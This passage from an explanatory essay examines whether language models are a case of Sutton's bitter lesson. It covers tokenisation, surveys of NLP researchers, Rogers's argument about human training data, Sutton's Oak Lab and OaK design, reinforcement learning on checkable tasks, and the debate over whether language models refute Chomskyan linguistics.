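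The case of tokenisation is undecided, though the trend favours Sutton. Byte models catch up with token-based models as computation grows, and H-Net's learned procedure for dividing text overtook a designed one on the same text. But the experiments with H-Net and plain byte models stop at between one and two billion parameters, and no one has shown the same advantage at the size of the leading models. The tokeniser is also a weak counterexample to the bitter lesson, because it has lasted mainly by saving computation. Its most linguistic feature is the rule that words end at spaces, which H-Net largely learned from data.

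## Do language models count as a case of the lesson? Surveys and disputes

Researchers can test pieces of built-in knowledge, such as parse trees and token boundaries, one at a time. It is harder to settle whether large language models as a whole are an example of the bitter lesson, because they learn from text that people wrote. Specialists disagree about this, and Sutton himself now has doubts.

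### What researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP) a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of all researchers who met that standard.

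Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with a series of controversial statements. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges, such as 20–40%. To average the guesses, the researchers treated each one as the midpoint of its range.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
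| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 12–19 points too low |
| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 12–19 points too low |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on recent linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 12–19 points too low |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
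| The field should make more use of insights from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Cautious guessing may explain part of it. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to choose a middle range, and respondents did overestimate several other unpopular views and underestimate several popular ones. But caution can't explain the second and third rows. Opinion there was split almost exactly in half, so cautious guesses would have been about right, yet respondents guessed much too low. Researchers in 2022 did overestimate their field's faith in scale and underestimate its faith in linguistics.

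The wording also affects what the figures mean. Agreeing with the first statement meant believing that scale was enough for practically *any* important problem, while agreeing with the second meant believing that linguistic structure was necessary for *some*. A researcher who expected scale to solve nine problems out of ten would have rejected the first statement and might have accepted the second. At least about a third of respondents must have agreed with neither (100 − 17 − 50 = 33), and some of them presumably expected progress to come from new general methods. That view is close to the moderate reading of Sutton's essay, which none of the questions tested.

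The sample leaned towards American academics, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Among women, 65% expected linguistic structure to be necessary, compared with 42% of men.

### After ChatGPT

Two later surveys covered similar topics but didn't repeat the 2022 questions, so we can't use them to measure how far opinion has moved. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research that drew on one of these surveys (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, it had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. About 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning that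 they would work with explicit rules and symbols. These respondents were as sceptical of scale as the NLP researchers, but they were asked about a much more ambitious goal.

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, although respondents were less sceptical about similar future systems. More than half thought that current systems lacked reasoning, generalisation and adaptability, the three qualities they most often associated with intelligence. Both surveys came before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer differently today.

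Some of the people behind the scaling effort also have doubts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that an "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models could do. However, figures examined by Cotra and colleagues show that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Larger computers, better ideas or both could explain the change.

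The field's working habits have clearly changed. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, many of whom had not expected the explosive growth of language models, which their own field had helped to invent. In July 2026 Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, gave a keynote at the field's main conference on what he called NLP's "success catastrophe". According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he thinks the pendulum Church described no longer swings, because the dominant methods need enormous resources and a few organisations hold most of the power. Liberman, who wrote the post, prefers to compare research communities to migrating herds, with small ones surviving at the margins, where the next fashion usually starts.

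Few researchers believed in 2022 that scale was enough, but the field then reorganised around models built by scaling up. Michael and colleagues point out that a majority vote can't settle such questions. Half of the experts surveyed expected some important problem to require explicit linguistic structure. The leading models have kept improving without it, though the forecast could still come true for languages with little text.

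### The knowledge in the training text

In her 2026 post for ICLR Blogposts, Rogers argues that scale and human knowledge are not really alternatives. Sutton warns researchers against building in their own understanding of a problem, but Rogers thinks this warning leaves a "giant loophole" for handcrafted training material. She reasons that models learn better from better data, and that only people can produce good text. If relying on human knowledge is a weakness in the long run, as Sutton holds, then language models share it.

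Unlike a chess program, which can generate its own games, a language model has to learn from what people happened to write, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. Rogers argues that text written by another model doesn't solve the problem, because that model also learned from people. She concludes that scaling has increased dependence on human knowledge while reducing researchers' control over it.

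Rogers's best evidence is data ablation, in which developers train models on different selections of text and keep the one that scores highest on chosen benchmarks. She sees this as a replacement for engineers writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern instead, but they still steer the system towards whatever the benchmarks test.

She expects the new practice to run into the same trouble as the old one, because a few patterns in language are very common and a great many are rare. If there were a million patterns, each with a frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank, as in Zipf's law for words, the thousand most common would account for 52% of all cases, the top ten thousand for 68%, and the top hundred thousand for 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns covered adds only 16 percentage points. Developers also don't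 know which patterns are missing, so they fix failures one at a time.

This is a fair description of the problem, but slow returns are not unique to human knowledge. Scaling laws show a similar pattern, and developers have kept paying for tenfold increases in scale. A network also doesn't need an example of every pattern, since it can treat "ship the organ" like "ship the piano" if it has learned that the two nouns are similar.

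Rogers's other example, FrontierMath, is weaker. OpenAI reported results on this set of very hard mathematics problems while it had exclusive access to the data, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed that access. Rogers takes this as a sign that even a company with so much talent finds that task-specific human knowledge is the best strategy. But she doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and she mentions that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without special access, though she distrusts the scores of closed systems in general. Scores have since risen rapidly. In September 2026, the Chinese technology news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and solved the last problem in that tier that no AI had yet solved.

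Rogers concludes that the supply of knowledge depends on people having a reason to contribute. Models will need new text as the world changes, and she would like learning methods that identify and reward the people whose writing improved a model. As a warning, she cites peer review at machine learning conferences, which relies on unrewarded volunteers and often produces careless or machine-written reviews.

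### Sutton's doubts and Oak Lab

Sutton shares some of these doubts. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether these models were a case of the lesson. They clearly use massive computation, he said, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That would be another case of the bitter lesson, with language models as the method overtaken.

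His main complaint is that a language model has no goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, sees what happens and receives a reward, which makes some actions better than others. A language model in a conversation gets no signal of whether its output was right. Patel replied that the model predicts the next token and learns from its mistakes. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model itself should output, whereas a prediction about the world would concern what happens in response. He added that the network does not change when a user's reply is unexpected.

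Sutton is right about a trained network, since its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. He goes too far when he says that there is no truth for such a model to learn. During pretraining, the next word of a real document is a fact, and the training process adjusts the network's parameters whenever it predicts that word badly.

Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why this had to fail, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people become attached to approaches based on human knowledge and then lose to methods that scale. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over a program that had started from human games supports him. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is a counterexample to "always" because it still combines human search rules with a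 learned network. Sutton was more cautious about the lesson itself, which he described as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. This claim is too strong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program and developers can use the result in training. It is more plausible where no quick check exists.

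In July Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, and started Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the founders' "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can't learn everything in advance and has to keep correcting its approximations. For the same reason they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

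The lab's long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* also reports that the lab expects to need much less computation than its rivals. This is consistent with the essay, which recommends methods that make good use of whatever computation is available, though it seems at odds with the popular version of the bitter lesson, in which the biggest computer wins.

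Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill for bringing about some state of affairs. An agent that noticed a rattling noise, for example, might set itself the goal of producing it, learn a skill for doing so, and then use that skill as a single step in a larger plan. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, adds that every part of the system keeps learning and that each connection adjusts its own learning speed. Hu Hanyan (2026), a reporter for the Chinese news site The Paper, reported that Sutton admitted in a speech presenting the design that July that nobody could build it immediately and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or twenty years. OaK is so far a research plan, so it provides no evidence about how well language models will do.

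### Designers' knowledge and everyone else's

According to The Decoder, Sutton says that people program knowledge into current models at design time, and that the models should discover it by learning instead. This is a loose use of "program", because nobody wrote the rule for subject–verb agreement into GPT-3. Sutton seems to count everything that happens before a model's release as design.

The 2019 essay, however, criticised researchers for building their own understanding of a problem into a system, and did not object to training data. Its success stories include speech recognisers that learned from human recordings and transcripts, and vision networks that learned from photographs people had labelled. If human data disqualifies language models, it also disqualifies these systems, leaving only chess and Go among Sutton's main examples.

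The two kinds of knowledge should also be kept apart because they require different amounts of expert labour. Producing more grammar rules and parsed sentences takes more of linguists' time, whereas Wikipedia's contributors wrote for their own purposes, and a language model can learn from their text without anyone describing what they know. The distinction weakens when developers pay for text or choose it to fix a particular failure. For example, commissioning a thousand sentences to teach a model that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb would be nearly the same as writing a rule for it.

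By the essay's own criteria, pretraining is a case of the lesson, because a general method that learns from data overtook systems with built-in grammar. This is compatible with Sutton's newer opinion, since language models could later be overtaken themselves, as the first AlphaGo was.

Patel accepts that human text is limited but doesn't think this makes language models a dead end. He returned to the question in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025). StationLM, a site that collects quotations from podcasts, records an analogy he took from Sutskever, who had compared training text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, but that doesn't mean a civilisation was wrong to use them. Patel also calls imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. This second point is less convincing, because pretraining shows the network the right token, while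 reinforcement learning tells an agent only how well its own choice turned out. Unlike a token prediction in pretraining, the agent's choice also affects what happens next.

### Learning by trial and error

Since pretraining is mostly imitation, developers now add a stage that works differently. They give the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, the adjustment for each attempt is

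change = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the attempt more likely

Suppose a model tries a problem ten times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.3. Training moves the network towards each correct attempt with a weight of 0.7 and away from each wrong one with a weight of −0.3. No one has to show the model a solution, so it can end up using methods that appear nowhere in its training text.

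Pretraining matters because the model must succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a success (1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%). If its chance is one in ten thousand, a hundred attempts will include a success only about 1% of the time. Patel made this argument in the interview when he said that imitation gives models a reasonable starting point.

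He cited a language model's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which top school students write proofs for unfamiliar problems. He suggested that the model must have had the goal of getting mathematics right. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was a special case. In his view, working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, like planning a sequence of moves, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

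Reinforcement learning fits the bitter lesson better than pretraining does, because computation produces new data, much as it did when AlphaZero played against itself. How far it extends is uncertain, for the reason Sutton gives and for others that Rogers raises. A company that let its customer service chatbot learn on real customers would subject them to its mistakes, so developers mostly avoid training models through real-world interactions. Rogers also cites Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning, as developers now practise it, takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining. People choose the tasks, write many of them and decide what counts as success.

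Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview with Sutton, illustrates her point. It advertised realistic environments for training AI agents, backed by a "massive network of subject-matter experts".

But choosing a task is different from explaining how to do it. People chose chess for AlphaZero and gave it the rules, and Sutton still counts its success as a victory for learning. Language models differ in how much human work they may need. AlphaZero played 44 million games from one short set of rules, while a developer who wants a model to be good at tax law, plumbing and Kinyarwanda may need separate tasks and graders for each. If every new skill takes more expert work, labour will limit this kind of training, as it limited the Penn Treebank. If skill at some tasks carries over to others, or if models can write and check tasks themselves, progress will depend more and more on computation. Rogers's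 objection is therefore a reason to measure how much human effort each improvement takes, but it doesn't show that the lesson fails for language.

### Does an engineering win refute a theory of language?

Sutton's essay is about how to build AI systems. Some scholars go further and argue that the success of language models disproves generative linguistics, the leading theory of how people know language. Noam Chomsky founded this tradition, which describes languages through explicit rules and structures. Many of its followers hold that children learn language so fast because they are born with limits on what a grammar can be.

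Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which first circulated in 2023, argues that networks have discovered grammar by predicting text, without the innate principles that some linguists considered indispensable. He goes further and treats the networks as theories of language in their own right. His analogy is a physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to distance squared, and who writes down a formula that allows for both:

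F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

At a distance of 2, the first law predicts a force of 0.5 and the second a force of 0.25. If the measured force is 0.25, the best value of α is 0, so fitting α selects the second law. Piantadosi thinks that training a language model selects from a vast range of possible theories in the same way, although the selected theory is spread over billions of numbers and is very hard to interpret.

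Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that we can learn little about people from a network's success. Children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, yet they speak largely according to the rules of their language by age three or four. Birds and planes both fly, but they are powered differently, and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov did not show how he thought. A theory can also predict well without being the right explanation, as when astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the movements of the planets fairly well.

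Kodner and colleagues add an argument from the mathematics of learning. No method can learn every possible language from a realistic amount of data in a realistic time, so any successful learner must rule out most possibilities in advance. A network that learned from as little text as a child does would therefore also have built-in limits, and they ask how these would differ from the universal grammar that Piantadosi rejects. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the limits must be specific to language. General preferences of the kind transformers seem to have, such as a preference for links between nearby words, would also meet the requirement.

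Kodner and colleagues also doubted that small models would get much better. The BabyLM competition has since produced a model that scored 80% on BLiMP's grammar tests after training on only 10 million words, which partly undercuts that doubt. Kodner and colleagues' criticism of BLiMP still matters. In two-thirds of its agreement sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, a model could get every answer right by matching the verb to the leftmost noun. That rule works for "the keys to the cabinet are" but would fail on "in the cabinet the keys are", where the leftmost noun is "cabinet".

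Mistakes are better evidence than scores that people and neural networks learn differently. Children learning English, German or Spanish make irregular verbs regular, as in "feeled", in 5% to 10% of cases. They rarely do the reverse, as in "wang" for "winged", and English-speaking children do so less than 0.2% of the time. Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks still don't reproduce this imbalance after forty years of improvements.

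Some linguists had nevertheless made claims about machines, and those claims have held up poorly. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) collects several. In 2011 Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could be much more powerful than bigram models. In 2015 another group claimed that a statistical system could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. Networks have since learned many dependencies of this general kind from plain text. Piantadosi has a strong case against predictions like these, but they concern what statistical systems can learn, and a theory of how children learn could be right even if they are wrong.

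Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position, arguing that language models are very useful for studying language but are not a complete theory of it. They also show why a sentence's probability is not a direct measure of whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49 and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^−55, so the ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as likely, because its words are more common. To test how well a model captures grammar, researchers have to compare sentences that differ only in grammaticality, as psychologists do with people.

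Critics argue that even success on well-matched tests is no evidence about human language if a network can learn any pattern. Chomsky and two colleagues argued in 2023 that language models learn possible languages and impossible ones, which no human community could speak, equally easily. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on natural text and on altered versions of it. One version reversed the word order, and another used a negation rule that depended on whether a count was odd or even. On a small dataset, the model's loss was 2.19 times as high for the reversed language as for the natural one, and 1.96 times as high for the counting rule. On the larger BabyLM corpus, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 0.97.

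These results give each side some support. GPT-2 had more trouble with reversed text on both datasets, so it is not equally good at everything. But when trained on more text, it learned the counting rule as easily as natural language, which Chomsky would have predicted. This also fits the learning curves, in which a network's initial biases matter less as its training text grows.

Some generative linguists want their field to change. Ramchand (2025) describes a proposal by Cristiano Chesi that they make their theories precise enough to compare with language models on a standard set of data. Linguistic theory would then have the kind of shared test that Liberman credits Jelinek with promoting in speech recognition. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, thinks the field's crisis has little to do with rigour and blames generative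 linguists' limited social ambitions.

### Where language technology still needs linguists

Schneider, Rogers and Webber organised a seminar on whether the practical success of language models makes computational linguistics, and perhaps linguistics itself, irrelevant. Opitz, Schneider and colleagues think it doesn't. They list six areas in which language technology still relies on linguistics: resources such as annotated data, evaluation, languages with little text, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), explanation, and the study of language itself.

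This is mostly compatible with the bitter lesson, because much of the list concerns understanding and measuring systems rather than building them. Hewitt and Manning used trees from the Penn Treebank to show that BERT had learned syntax, although BERT's developers had not needed those trees to build it. People who knew English grammar wrote the templates for BLiMP's pairs of sentences, which differ just enough to make one grammatical and the other not. More computation can raise a model's score on such a test, but to write the test someone has to know that "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" is ungrammatical.

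Languages with little text are the exception. For them, linguistic knowledge can improve the system itself, as it did for KinyaBERT. SLE's *Large Language Models for Linguistics* (2025), a call for papers from a European linguistics society, points out that language models tend to excel in English and struggle with low-resource languages. They also struggle with dialects and other non-standard varieties, even those of widely spoken languages. Collecting more text can't always fix this, because people seldom write in some of these varieties. The call also mentions the worry that models trained mostly on standard text reinforce the idea that the standard variety is the correct one.
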